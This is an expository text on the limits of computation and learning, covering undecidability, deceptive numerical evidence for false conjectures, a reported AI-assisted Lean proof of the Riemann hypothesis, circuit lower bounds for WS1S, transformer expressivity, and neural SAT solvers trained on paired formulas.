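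The undecidability of the halting problem quickly implies Gödel's incompleteness theorem for any axioms of arithmetic that an algorithm can recognize and that prove only true sentences.

1. Suppose they prove every true sentence.
2. For any P and x, either "P halts on x" or "P never halts on x" is true, so one of them has a proof.
3. A program could write out all proofs until it found one of the two. It would always stop and always be right.
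4. That program would decide halting, which Turing's diagonal argument rules out. The axioms therefore miss some true sentence.

If the axioms include the basic facts of arithmetic, some true sentence of the form "P never halts on x" cannot be proved from them. The unprovable sentence is about a program that never halts because, when a program does halt, the record of its run proves it. Adding the sentence as a new axiom leaves another one unprovable, since the same argument applies to the longer list. Gödel's proof came before Turing's and used a sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof from these axioms".

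Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can even define the set of true arithmetic sentences. We can give every sentence a code number and list all the formulas with one blank for a number as F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on. If some formula held for exactly the code numbers of true sentences, we could write the formula "Fₙ with n in its blank is not true", where n is the blank. This formula would also be on the list, say as F₇₀. With 70 in the blank, it becomes a sentence that is true exactly if it is not true, so no formula can define truth.

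Halting can be defined in arithmetic, using the formula about coded runs, but arithmetical truth cannot. Truth is therefore harder to decide than halting, and even a machine that could answer every halting question could not be programmed to decide which statements of arithmetic are true.

### Turning a conjecture into a program

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program that tests these numbers in order and stops at the first exception will halt exactly if the conjecture is false. The same applies to any claim that every number n has some property, provided a program can check the property for each n. If such a claim is false, checking a counterexample is enough to refute it from the usual axioms. So if somebody showed that those axioms can neither prove nor refute Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture would have to be true.

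The Riemann hypothesis does not look like a claim of this kind. It concerns the *zeta function* ζ(s), which equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when s is greater than 1. Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers. It has zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½.

Mathematicians know many equivalent statements, several of which appear in the survey *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias found one that needs only school mathematics. Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n, and let Hₙ be 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly if, for every n from 1 up,

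σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + exp(Hₙ) × ln(Hₙ).

For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the right-hand side is about 28.32. A program can test each n in turn and stop at the first one whose divisor sum exceeds the right-hand side. Yedidia and Aaronson, who built the 7,910-state machine whose halting cannot be settled in set theory, also built a 5,372-state machine that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false.

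This conversion does not work directly for every conjecture. According to the twin prime conjecture, beyond every number there are two primes that differ by 2. A program can search for the next pair, but if there were no more pairs, no finite search would show that.

### Three false conjectures with good records

In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every whole number x greater than 1, at least half of the numbers from 1 to x have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Of the numbers from 1 to 10, for example, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 have an odd number of prime factors and the other five have an even number. Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that the conjecture is false, without giving a counterexample. In 1980 Minoru Tanaka showed that the smallest counterexample is x = 906,150,257.

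The Mertens conjecture uses a similar count but leaves out every number divisible by a square such as 4 or 9. Let M(x) be the number of remaining numbers up to x with an even number of prime factors, minus the number with an odd number. The conjecture is that M(x) always lies between −√x and √x. According to *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021), Thomas Stieltjes proposed it in an 1885 letter, and Franz Mertens proposed it in 1897 based on numerical evidence. Stieltjes also claimed to have proved a weaker version but never published a proof, and most experts now believe that version is false too.

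The numerical evidence for the conjecture is very strong. *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (2025) cites a calculation by Hurst in which M(x) stays within 0.571√x of zero for every x from 33 to 10¹⁶. But Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved the conjecture false in 1985. *Randomness of Mobius coefficents and brownian motion* (2021) recounts their result that M(x)/√x sometimes rises above 1.06 and sometimes falls below −1.009. They did not identify any x where this happens.

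Nobody has yet identified a specific counterexample to the Mertens conjecture. Kim and Nguyen (2025) showed in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture* that the first one is at most about e^(1.96 × 10¹⁹), a number with about 8.5 billion billion digits. An earlier numerical study had predicted a vastly larger value, near e^(5.15 × 10²³). So the computed values were a poor guide to both whether the conjecture fails and where.

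The third conjecture concerns π(x), the number of primes up to x. The logarithmic integral li(x), which is the area under the curve 1/ln t from 0 to x, is a good estimate. It is slightly too high for every x from 2 up that anyone has checked, and the excess tends to grow.

| x | π(x) | li(x) − π(x), rounded |
|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 168 | 10 |
| 10⁶ | 78,498 | 130 |
| 10⁹ | 50,847,534 | 1,701 |
| 10¹² | 37,607,912,018 | 38,263 |
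| 10¹⁵ | 29,844,570,422,669 | 1,052,619 |

In 1914 John Littlewood proved that π(x), the number of primes up to x, overtakes the logarithmic integral li(x) and falls behind it again infinitely many times, even though li(x) is larger in every small case. Researchers have since shown that π(x) never overtakes li(x) below 10¹⁹. In 2000 Carter Bays and Richard Hudson located a crossing near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, which is probably the first.

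### Why the crossing comes so late

Riemann found an exact formula for π(x) in terms of the zeros of the zeta function. If all the zeros have real part ½, then for large x it gives approximately

li(x) − π(x) ≈ (√x / ln x) × (1 + 2 sin(γ₁ ln x)/γ₁ + 2 sin(γ₂ ln x)/γ₂ + …).

Here γ₁ ≈ 14.13, γ₂ ≈ 21.02 and so on are the imaginary parts of the zeros. The 1 in the brackets comes from squares of primes, because li(x) approximates a count in which the square of each prime adds an extra half. As an estimate of the number of primes up to x, it is therefore too high by about half the number of primes up to √x.

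Each sine term is a wave that alternately raises and lowers the total. For π(x) to overtake li(x), the waves must add up to less than −1. The largest wave can lower the total by at most 0.14 and the next by at most 0.10. Even if the 20 largest all reached their lowest points together, they would add up to only −0.98. A crossing therefore requires many waves of different frequencies to be low at almost the same time, which is rare. It happens eventually because the maximum contributions of all the waves add up to infinity.

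The waves also depend on ln x rather than x. The slowest wave completes a cycle each time x grows by about 56%. Checking every number up to 10¹⁹ is an enormous computation, but it covers only about 100 of these cycles, and the known crossing comes after about 1,600.

In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak estimated that π(x) exceeds li(x) for about 0.000026% of values of x, measured on the scale of ln x. Their estimate assumes the Riemann hypothesis and that the waves' frequencies are linearly independent over the rational numbers. A learner that always answered "li(x) is larger" would be right for almost every x by this measure, even though the claim that li(x) is larger for every x is false.

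M(x)/√x is also a sum of waves with these frequencies. To refute the Mertens conjecture, Odlyzko and te Riele looked for a value of ln x at which many of the waves are near their peaks. They turned this into a search for short vectors in a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in many dimensions (Rozmarynowycz and Kim, 2023, *A new upper bound on the smallest counterexample to the Mertens conjecture*). A fast algorithm for such searches had appeared three years before their disproof. The method finds where a large value must occur without computing M(x) there.

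### Similar evidence for a true conjecture

A zero with real part β produces a wave in the prime count that grows roughly like x^β. The Riemann hypothesis therefore limits every wave to growth of about √x. It is equivalent to the statement that, for every ε > 0, M(x) stays within a constant multiple of x^(½+ε). The Mertens conjecture is only slightly stronger. All the computed values of M(x) fit both, but the Mertens conjecture is false and the Riemann hypothesis is still unproved.

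Jørgen Pedersen Gram located the first 15 nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function in 1903, and in 2020 David Platt and Tim Trudgian confirmed that more than 12 trillion of them have real part ½.

| Conjecture | Checked without finding a failure | Label | First failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pólya | up to 906,150,256 | false | 906,150,257 |
| Mertens | up to 10¹⁶ | false | below e^(1.96 × 10¹⁹) |
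| li(x) is always larger than π(x) | up to 10¹⁹ | false | probably near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶ |
| Riemann | 12 trillion zeros | true | none |

The rule "a conjecture is true if it holds in the first million cases" is a proxy for truth, and it gives the wrong answer for three of these four conjectures. We can't estimate its usual error rate from these examples, because the three false conjectures are famous for being misleading.

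A simple probability model would have predicted better. Suppose a coin flip decided whether each number counted in M(x) added or subtracted 1. Then M(x) would almost certainly obey the bound equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis but break the Mertens bound infinitely often. The model gives the right answer about both conjectures, but, as with the Antihydra machine, it proves nothing about a deterministic sequence.

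### How the Riemann hypothesis was settled

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. It also covers *Dirichlet L-functions*, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes leaving a given remainder, such as 1 when divided by 4. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Alpöge's timeline runs through October and ends on 16 November. Alpöge steered the research towards a promising approach but admitted to limited mastery of some of the mathematics, and wrote that Claude had moved far ahead near the end.

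According to Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof derives the hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes and two further estimates. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but also limited in size. These two requirements conflict. In the simplest case, a non-zero whole number divisible by 1,000 is at least 1,000 in size, so an upper limit on a number's size also limits how divisible it can be. In the proof, this conflict leads to estimates with the exponent ½.

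Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it before there was a proof.
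2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem at the end is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two separate tools compared them.
4. Several independently written checkers accept the proof.

A mistake in a checker could still make it accept a false proof. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had helped expose several bugs earlier that year in Lean's *kernel*, the small program that checks every step. Breitner therefore wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem. That proof relies on set theory. Some outside assumption is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

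Checking the proof took much less time than finding it. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed six checkers.

The Lean code proves the whole theorem, but people are taking longer to understand the proof. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November, and it still depends on thirteen statements that it does not prove outright.

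### One proof, many labels

Mathematicians had already proved many theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…". International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out that a proof confirms all of these at once. One is Lowell Schoenfeld's 1976 result that the hypothesis implies that π(x) is within √x × ln x / (8π) of li(x) for every x from 2,657 up. That bound is now a theorem, Lagarias's inequality is known to hold for every n, and Yedidia and Aaronson's 5,372-state machine is known to run forever.

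The proof also supersedes a recent result. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reports that on 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This is the claim that the real parts of the zeros are below some fixed number less than 1, which the full hypothesis implies.

*A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* calculated that confirming the Mertens conjecture up to e^(10¹⁹) would rule out simple zeros with real part above 0.51 up to a very large height. It took this as a sign that looking for the exact first counterexample was futile, since the search would reveal so much about the zeros. That reason no longer applies, because the new proof already rules out such zeros at every height, but the numbers are still far too large to search one by one.

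### Which statements get settled

OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Which problems ended up in the 372 depended on what this model could do, so they are not a random sample of the 4,000. Testing a truth predictor only on newly settled statements would reveal little about its accuracy on the other 91%.

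The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this objection than most recent results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that people could previously ask whether AI was solving those famous problems that happened to be easy for it. People had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a test, so its proof is better evidence of what AI can do, but the set of labelled statements is no more representative. A statement that the usual axioms cannot settle will never join that set unless mathematicians adopt stronger axioms.

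False conjectures also differ in how easily they can be refuted. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* describes how Alpöge and an Anthropic model refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a claim from 1939 about when certain functions built from polynomials can be reversed. The refutation was a single formula that anyone can check with algebra. A search like this one can refute a conjecture that has a compact counterexample. If the first counterexample is as large as those for Mertens or li(x), refuting the conjecture requires a theoretical argument, and until somebody finds one, the conjecture looks just like a true one that nobody has proved.

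## A decidable logic whose short sentences no feasible circuit can judge

No algorithm can decide the truth of every sentence about the whole numbers, but decision procedures exist for some weaker languages, including the logic WS1S. Even so, a circuit that could judge every WS1S sentence of up to 610 symbols would not fit in the known universe. Larry Stockmeyer first published this theorem in his 1974 thesis, and Stockmeyer and Meyer's *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem in Logic* (2002) gives the full proof. Unlike the hardness theorem for n×n chess, this theorem applies to a finite set of instances, so it limits what any physical learner can hold.

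### Sentences about numbers and finite sets

WS1S is short for the *weak monadic second-order theory of one successor*. Its variables stand either for numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, or for finite sets of numbers. A sentence can state that one number comes directly after another or that a number belongs to a set, and can combine such statements with "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is". It cannot add or multiply two variables. Stockmeyer and Meyer also allow shorthand such as <, decimal constants and x + 4, which shortens sentences without making the language more expressive. Here is an example with 31 symbols:

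∃A(0∈A ∧ 6∈A ∧ ∀a(a<6 ⇒ (a∈A ⇔ a+1∉A)))

The sentence means that some finite set A contains 0 and 6 and, for every number a below 6, contains exactly one of a and a + 1. It is true, because {0, 2, 4, 6} is such a set. If we replace both 6s with 7s, it becomes false, because a set that starts with 0 and alternates must leave out 7. The original sentence therefore expresses that 6 is even.

Around 1960 Büchi and Elgot showed that WS1S is decidable by translating its formulas into finite automata. We can write a finite set as a row of 0s and 1s, so {0, 2, 4, 6} becomes 1010101. A formula's automaton reads the rows of the sets the formula mentions and accepts them if the formula holds. The algorithm handles "not" by swapping accepting and rejecting, "and" by running two automata side by side, and "there is a set A" by letting the automaton guess A's row while reading. Removing the guesswork means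 tracking every state the automaton might be in, which can turn k states into 2ᵏ. Each switch between "for every" and "there is" can add another exponential. Albert Meyer proved in 1972 that no algorithm can decide WS1S in time bounded by a tower of exponentials of fixed height.

In practice the automata often stay small. MONA, a program from Aarhus University, uses this method to decide many sentences that come up when engineers verify hardware and software.

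### Describing a function that no small circuit computes

A table can list the answers to any finite set of questions, so Stockmeyer and Meyer measured how large a circuit must be to give the answers. They defined its size as the number of *gates*, where each gate computes one output bit from two input bits. Their alphabet has 63 symbols, so six bits encode each symbol and a sentence of 610 symbols becomes 3,660 input bits. Shorter sentences are padded with blanks to that length. The circuit has one output, which must be 1 exactly when the sentence is true.

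Any such circuit has more than 10¹²⁵ gates. By Stockmeyer and Meyer's estimate, that is as many protons as the known universe could hold if they were packed tightly. The proof has four steps:

1. There are 2^(2⁴³⁰) ways to assign a yes or no to every string of 430 bits. Now consider circuits with 2⁴²⁰ NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. Each gate takes two inputs from fewer than 430 + 2⁴²⁰ candidates, so there are at most about 2^(2^429.7) circuits. That is fewer than the number of functions, so some functions have no circuit of this size.
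2. Put all the functions in a fixed order and let f₀ be the first one without such a circuit.
3. For each string x of 430 bits, write a WS1S sentence of 610 symbols that is true exactly when f₀(x) is yes.
4. Suppose a circuit with at most 2⁴¹⁷ gates could judge all these sentences. Put a comparatively tiny circuit in front of it that turns x into the sentence about x. Together they compute f₀ with fewer than 2⁴²⁰/5 gates. Five NAND gates are enough to replace any gate, so f₀ would have a circuit with 2⁴²⁰ NAND gates after all, which contradicts step 2.

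The judging circuit therefore needs more than 2⁴¹⁷ gates, or about 3.4 × 10¹²⁵.

In step 3, the surprising one, a finite set F represents a function by containing the code number of each string for which the answer is yes. The sentence states that some set F contains the code number of x, that no circuit with 2⁴²⁰ NAND gates computes F, and that some circuit of that size computes each set earlier in the order. The code number takes 133 digits, and the other 477 symbols are the same for every x.

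So few symbols can describe such large circuits because a finite set can be enormous. The sentence describes a set whose row of 0s and 1s splits into blocks of 430 digits, which count upwards in binary with the lowest digit first: 000…, 100…, 010…, 110… and so on. The whole count follows from one short rule, that a digit changes in the next block exactly when all the lower digits in the current block are 1. These blocks number the gates. Other sets record each gate's two inputs and its output.

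Stockmeyer and Meyer compare the argument to the Berry paradox about "the least integer not nameable in fewer than nineteen syllables". That phrase has eighteen syllables, so it names a number that is supposed to have no name that short. The sentence about f₀ avoids the contradiction because it describes the function without giving a fast way to compute it.

### Neural networks as circuits

A neural network running on a computer adds, multiplies and compares numbers with a fixed number of bits. Each operation takes a fixed number of gates, so we can write the whole network as a circuit with its weights built in as constants. If the network generates reasoning before its answer, we copy the circuit once for each token it generates and feed each copy's output into the later copies.

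Suppose a model performs 10¹⁵ operations per token, each taking 10,000 gates, and writes a billion tokens before it answers. Unrolled into a circuit, the whole computation has 10²⁸ gates. The model still fails on at least one WS1S sentence of up to 610 symbols, and so would a model that did 10⁹⁰ times as much computation.

The bound also applies to ordinary programs, because we can unroll a program's run into a circuit. Nicholas Pippenger and Michael Fischer proved in 1979 that a circuit needs only on the order of T log T gates to simulate T steps of a Turing machine. Random bits hardly help. For sentences of up to 614 symbols, a circuit that uses them and is right at least two-thirds of the time on each sentence still needs more than 10¹²⁵ gates. Stockmeyer and Meyer give no figure for quantum computers, but they expect a similar result for sentences with thousands of symbols.

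The bound holds however the network was trained, even if the training data included the correct label for every sentence. A *bounded learner* has a fixed limit on its size and on the computation it spends per instance. No bounded learner we could build can therefore correctly judge every sentence up to the length of a paragraph. It could still judge many sentences correctly and answer "unknown" for the rest. The errors that the theorem proves must occur are a very small share of all sentences, and how common the hard ones are is a separate question about average-case hardness.

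### What transformers can compute as inputs grow

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal studied *transformers*, the networks behind language models, on inputs of unlimited length. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers that answers immediately can decide only problems in the class *TC0*. These are the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates can decide, if the gates can count how many of their inputs are 1. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the transformer have at most on the order of log n bits for an input of length n. Blank "pause" tokens give the network more room to compute without recording anything, but they do not take it beyond TC0.

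Writing down intermediate results makes a transformer more powerful. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved, under similar assumptions, that transformers allowed polynomially many tokens of reasoning can decide exactly the problems in P. Each token can record one step of a Turing machine, so these transformers can decide every problem in P. They can't decide any others, because an ordinary computer can simulate all their steps in polynomial time.

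n×n chess without a fifty-move rule is provably outside P, so no such transformer can decide all its positions. This conclusion needs no unproved assumption as long as one network, or one polynomial-time program that produces the networks, covers every board size.

That condition matters for trained systems. If a laboratory with unlimited time trained a separate network for each board size, the weights might contain useful information that no polynomial-time program could find. Ruling this out would require a proof that n×n chess has no polynomial-size circuits. Even the weaker claim that some problem in NEXP, a class that contains EXPTIME, has no such circuits is still a conjecture. Atserias, Buss and Müller show that this conjecture is consistent with a fairly strong theory of arithmetic, and suggest that their result is the best evidence for it so far. The WS1S bound covers every circuit,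 however it was found, so it also applies to networks trained with unlimited time.

These results describe what a transformer could compute with suitable weights, which training may not find. Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested twelve models on tasks that require tracking a changing state through a series of fixed steps. On one task, PermutationProbe, models were right 17% to 42% of the time when reasoning in text and 76% to 94% of the time with tools. Without tools, accuracy fell below 50% at a depth between 19 and 31. Yiu attributes the failures to the architecture, partly because further training on ideal reasoning traces added less than three percentage points. This is only modest evidence for a fixed limit, since different training might have worked better.

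### A disputed proof about language models

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, claim a much lower limit. A language model performs about N²d operations on a prompt of N tokens, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. For example, a small Llama model performed 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt. They conclude that a model will unavoidably "hallucinate" if its prompt contains a task that takes n³ steps or more, with n smaller than N. They base this on Hartmanis and Stearns's theorem that more time lets machines decide more problems. They also conclude that models cannot reliably check one another's work on such tasks.

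The proof fails because N²d is the number of operations needed to produce one token, and a model can write many. In yonkeltron's forum thread *Hallucination Stations*, the commenter hwayne compares the proof to arguing that a processor cannot sort a list because it does a fixed amount of work per clock cycle. One of the paper's examples, multiplying two n×n matrices, takes fewer operations than producing a single token. Written out in the prompt, the matrices fill at least about 2n² tokens, so N² is at least about 4n⁴, which is more than the n³ steps of the school method.

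Hartmanis and Stearns's theorem also shows only that some problems need more time, not that a model will answer every prompt about them incorrectly. Sikka and Sikka get around this by counting a correct answer as a hallucination if the model did not carry out the full computation.

The commenter also objects that checking an answer can be far easier than finding it, as with every yes-instance of a problem in NP. Sikka and Sikka consider a harder kind of check, whether a given route through 20 cities is the shortest. They assume that the checker must compare all of the roughly 10¹⁷ routes, but a standard method that builds the best routes out of shorter ones needs only about 4 × 10⁸ steps.

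Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape their limit, because each step still takes the same amount of computation and the number of tokens is too small for many tasks. The first reason conflicts with the theorem that a model generating polynomially many tokens can solve any problem in P. The second is sound, since a model that stops after a fixed number of tokens has done a limited amount of computation. Even so, the limit applies to a model working alone. According to Futurism's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, Vishal Sikka told Wired that components built around a model can overcome it.

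### Game networks written without training

We can also turn a circuit into a network. Many networks use the function ReLU(z), which is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. If a and b are bits, ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, so it computes "and". The formula ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 only when exactly one of them is 1, which is the operation needed for a nim-sum.

*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* uses such formulas to build networks for ten games. Claude Sonnet 5, a language model, worked out the weights from each game's rules, without training the networks on examples. Where its tactical rules chose a wrong move, it could store an exception for that position. The table shows how many positions each exact network had to store. The two chess networks in the table come from a separate attempt by Claude Opus 5.

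| Game | Positions | Stored positions |
|---|---|---|
| Nim, three heaps of up to 7 | 512 | 0 |
| Wythoff's game, two heaps of up to 7 | 64 | 57 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 4,520 | 80 |
| Dots and Boxes, 2×2 | 4,095 | 556 |
| Connect Four, 4×5 board, three in a row | 104,399 | 751 |
| Othello, 4×4 | 45,387 | 2,537 |
| King and rook v. king | 175,168 | 175,168 |
| King and queen v. king | 144,508 | 144,508 |

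The Nim network has 4,323 parameters and applies Bouton's rule directly. In the other games, the number of exceptions depends heavily on how well simple tactics work. The small Connect Four board has more than twice as many positions as the small Othello board but needs less than a third as many exceptions, partly because completing a line in Connect Four wins immediately and Othello has no such move.

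Full-size boards have too many positions to find all the exceptions, so the Connect Four and Othello networks used tactical rules alone. They won at least 86% of their games against random play but lost all 1,600 games against programs that looked three or four moves ahead.

Tactical rules also failed in the chess endings. Sonnet's queen network found every available mate in one, but it won only 9.13% of full games against the most stubborn defence. Sonnet's rook network won 0.57% and often lost its rook. Opus's tactical rules could force mate against every defence from 29.16% of the queen positions and 8.66% of the rook positions. With one stored entry per position, Opus's networks won from every position, in at most ten moves with the queen and sixteen with the rook. Such a network can therefore represent perfect play, but Opus did not find a compact way to do it.

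Nobody has proved that the tables need to be this large. In Wythoff's game, players take counters from one heap or equal numbers from both, and the losing positions follow a formula based on the golden ratio. A circuit for large heaps could multiply by the golden ratio to enough decimal places, so its size would depend on the number of digits in the heap sizes instead of the number of positions. Chess beginners learn a short method for mating with a rook. The method doesn't always give the fastest mate, but it suggests that a much smaller network could win from every position.

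## Satisfiability and the bias of labels that are cheap to produce

No circuit that fits in the known universe can correctly decide every short WS1S sentence, even if its designers have all the correct labels. For most learners, the first obstacle is that correct labels take a lot of computation to produce. One example is *Boolean satisfiability*, or SAT, the standard NP-complete problem. A program can quickly generate correctly labelled SAT formulas, but if NP and coNP are different classes, every such program leaves some formulas out.

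### Two labels, one short certificate

A SAT formula is a list of *clauses* about variables that can be true or false. Each clause joins one or more *literals* with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. The formula is *satisfiable* if some assignment of true and false makes at least one literal true in every clause. Here is a formula with three clauses:

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)

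The formula is satisfiable, because x = true, y = false, z = true works. The only other solution is x = false, y = true, z = false. If we add the clauses (not x or y) and (x or not y), the formula becomes unsatisfiable, because they force x and y to be equal, and x and y differ in both solutions.

A satisfying assignment is a short certificate that a formula is satisfiable, since anyone can check it against each clause. The obvious way to show that a formula is unsatisfiable is to try every assignment, which means 8 assignments for three variables but about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Modern solvers rule out huge numbers of assignments at once and can handle some practical formulas with millions of variables. When a solver finds that a formula is unsatisfiable, the record of its search is a proof, but it can be exponentially long. Nobody knows a kind of certificate that is short for every unsatisfiable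 formula, and if NP ≠ coNP, none exists.

### The threshold in random formulas

In *3-SAT*, which is also NP-complete, every clause has three literals. In a random formula, each clause uses three different variables chosen at random, each negated with probability ½. The ratio of clauses to variables then largely determines the label. Large random formulas are almost always satisfiable below a threshold ratio, which *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) puts at about 4.267, and almost never satisfiable above it.

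A random clause is false under one-eighth of all assignments, so a formula with n variables and αn clauses has on average 2ⁿ × (7/8)^(αn) solutions. When α exceeds 5.19, this average shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so almost no large formula above that ratio has a solution. The true threshold is lower because a few formulas with enormous numbers of solutions keep the average high even when most formulas have none.

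Solvers generally take longest on formulas near the threshold. For random formulas with 75 variables, *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) found that the median number of choices a solver made peaked at about 4.26 clauses per variable. With few clauses, there are many solutions and a solver soon finds one. With many clauses, a wrong choice soon produces a contradiction, so the solver can abandon it early. Near the threshold, there are few solutions if any, and contradictions appear only after many choices. Formulas well above the threshold are easier, but the work standard solvers do on them still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

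The threshold also creates a surrogate concept for satisfiability. If the training formulas vary widely in their ratio of clauses to variables, a learner can get most labels right by computing that ratio, without checking whether the clauses conflict.

### NeuroSAT's training pairs

Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, designed their training data to prevent this. They added random clauses to a formula one at a time, running a conventional solver, MiniSat, after each addition, until the formula became unsatisfiable. Then they negated one literal in the last clause, which made the formula satisfiable again.

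The second label needs no solver. Every solution of the earlier clauses makes all the literals in the last clause false, since otherwise the formula would still be satisfiable. Negating any one of those literals therefore makes the last clause true, so the earlier solutions satisfy the new formula. In the example above, after the clause (not x or y), the only solution is x = false, y = true, z = false. Adding (x or not y) rules out that solution, and changing the added clause to (not x or not y) restores it.

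The two formulas in a pair have the same number of clauses and variables but opposite labels. With 40 variables, each formula has almost 200 clauses and about a thousand literals, and the two differ in only one literal. An LSTM, the kind of network that failed at Nim, did no better than chance, even on the formulas it was trained on.

NeuroSAT, a neural network, represents a formula as a graph with a node for each literal and each clause. Every node holds a list of numbers. In each round of *message passing*, the network updates each clause's numbers using those of the literals it contains, then updates each literal's numbers using those of its clauses and its negation. After the last round, the network computes a score for each literal and uses the average to predict whether the formula is satisfiable. Renaming the variables or reordering the clauses cannot change the result, and the same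 network can run on formulas of any size for any number of rounds.

Selsam and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on millions of formulas with 10 to 40 variables, using 26 rounds. Each formula's only label was one bit, satisfiable or not. On new formulas with 40 variables, NeuroSAT classified 85% correctly, including 96% of the unsatisfiable ones and 73% of the satisfiable ones.

NeuroSAT had learned to search for solutions, although its training data contained none. On a typical satisfiable formula, its output stays at "unsatisfiable" with low confidence for several rounds, then switches abruptly to "satisfiable" with high confidence. The literals' numbers then form two clusters. Setting the literals in one cluster to true and those in the other to false gave a solution for 70% of the satisfiable formulas. NeuroSAT never becomes confident that a formula is unsatisfiable. An output of "unsatisfiable"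 means only that it has not found a solution yet, just as reaching a time limit means only that a program has not halted yet.

### Longer runs and other problems

A search can run for more rounds than were used in training. On satisfiable formulas with 200 variables, five times the largest training size, NeuroSAT solved under 10% with the usual 26 rounds and 25% with four times as many rounds.

Selsam and colleagues also translated four kinds of graph problem into SAT, including whether a graph's points can be coloured with three, four or five colours so that no neighbours match. With 512 rounds, NeuroSAT found solutions for 85% of the 4,888 satisfiable formulas. Survey propagation, a message-passing method designed by people, solved none of them on its own. This is good evidence that the network had learned a search that works beyond its training formulas. But the graphs had only about ten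 points each, and the team left out the unsatisfiable formulas, so the 85% is not comparable with the accuracy on 40-variable formulas.

Selsam and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on formulas in which every unsatisfiable one contained one of three small contradictions, each three to nine clauses long. This network, NeuroUNSAT, labelled all its test formulas correctly, apparently by recognizing the three contradictions, and they do not expect it to recognize others. Its perfect score is therefore much weaker evidence of having learned satisfiability than NeuroSAT's 85% on its own test.

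### Closer to the threshold

*Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues, 2026) compares NeuroSAT and a later network, QuerySAT, with conventional methods that start from a random assignment and repeatedly change one variable. The networks trained on random formulas with 16 to 256 variables and ran for more rounds on larger ones. The first two columns of results show the share of satisfiable test formulas that each method solved at these sizes. The last two show the estimated highest clause ratio at which each method would find solutions in very large formulas.

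| Method | 3-SAT solved | 4-SAT solved | Ratio reached, 3-SAT | Ratio reached, 4-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 84.5% | 47.5% | 3.8 | at most about 8.1 |
| QuerySAT | 92.4% | 66.6% | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| Simulated annealing | 98.8% | 82.6% | 4.1 | 9.5 |
| Focused Metropolis search | 99.98% | 95.2% | 4.2 | 9.8 |

The satisfiability thresholds are 4.267 for 3-SAT and 9.931 for 4-SAT, in which each clause has four literals. All four methods stop finding solutions below these thresholds, where solutions still exist, and the networks generally stop earliest. Both networks did worse on formulas with 1,024 variables, four times the largest training size. Running a network longer therefore helps with larger formulas but does not fully make up for the added difficulty.

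The percentages probably overstate every method's success rate. Skenderi and colleagues counted a formula as satisfiable only if at least one method in the study solved it, so a satisfiable formula that none of them solved doesn't lower any method's percentage. Termination benchmarks have a similar gap because they omit programs that nobody has proved either to terminate or to run forever.

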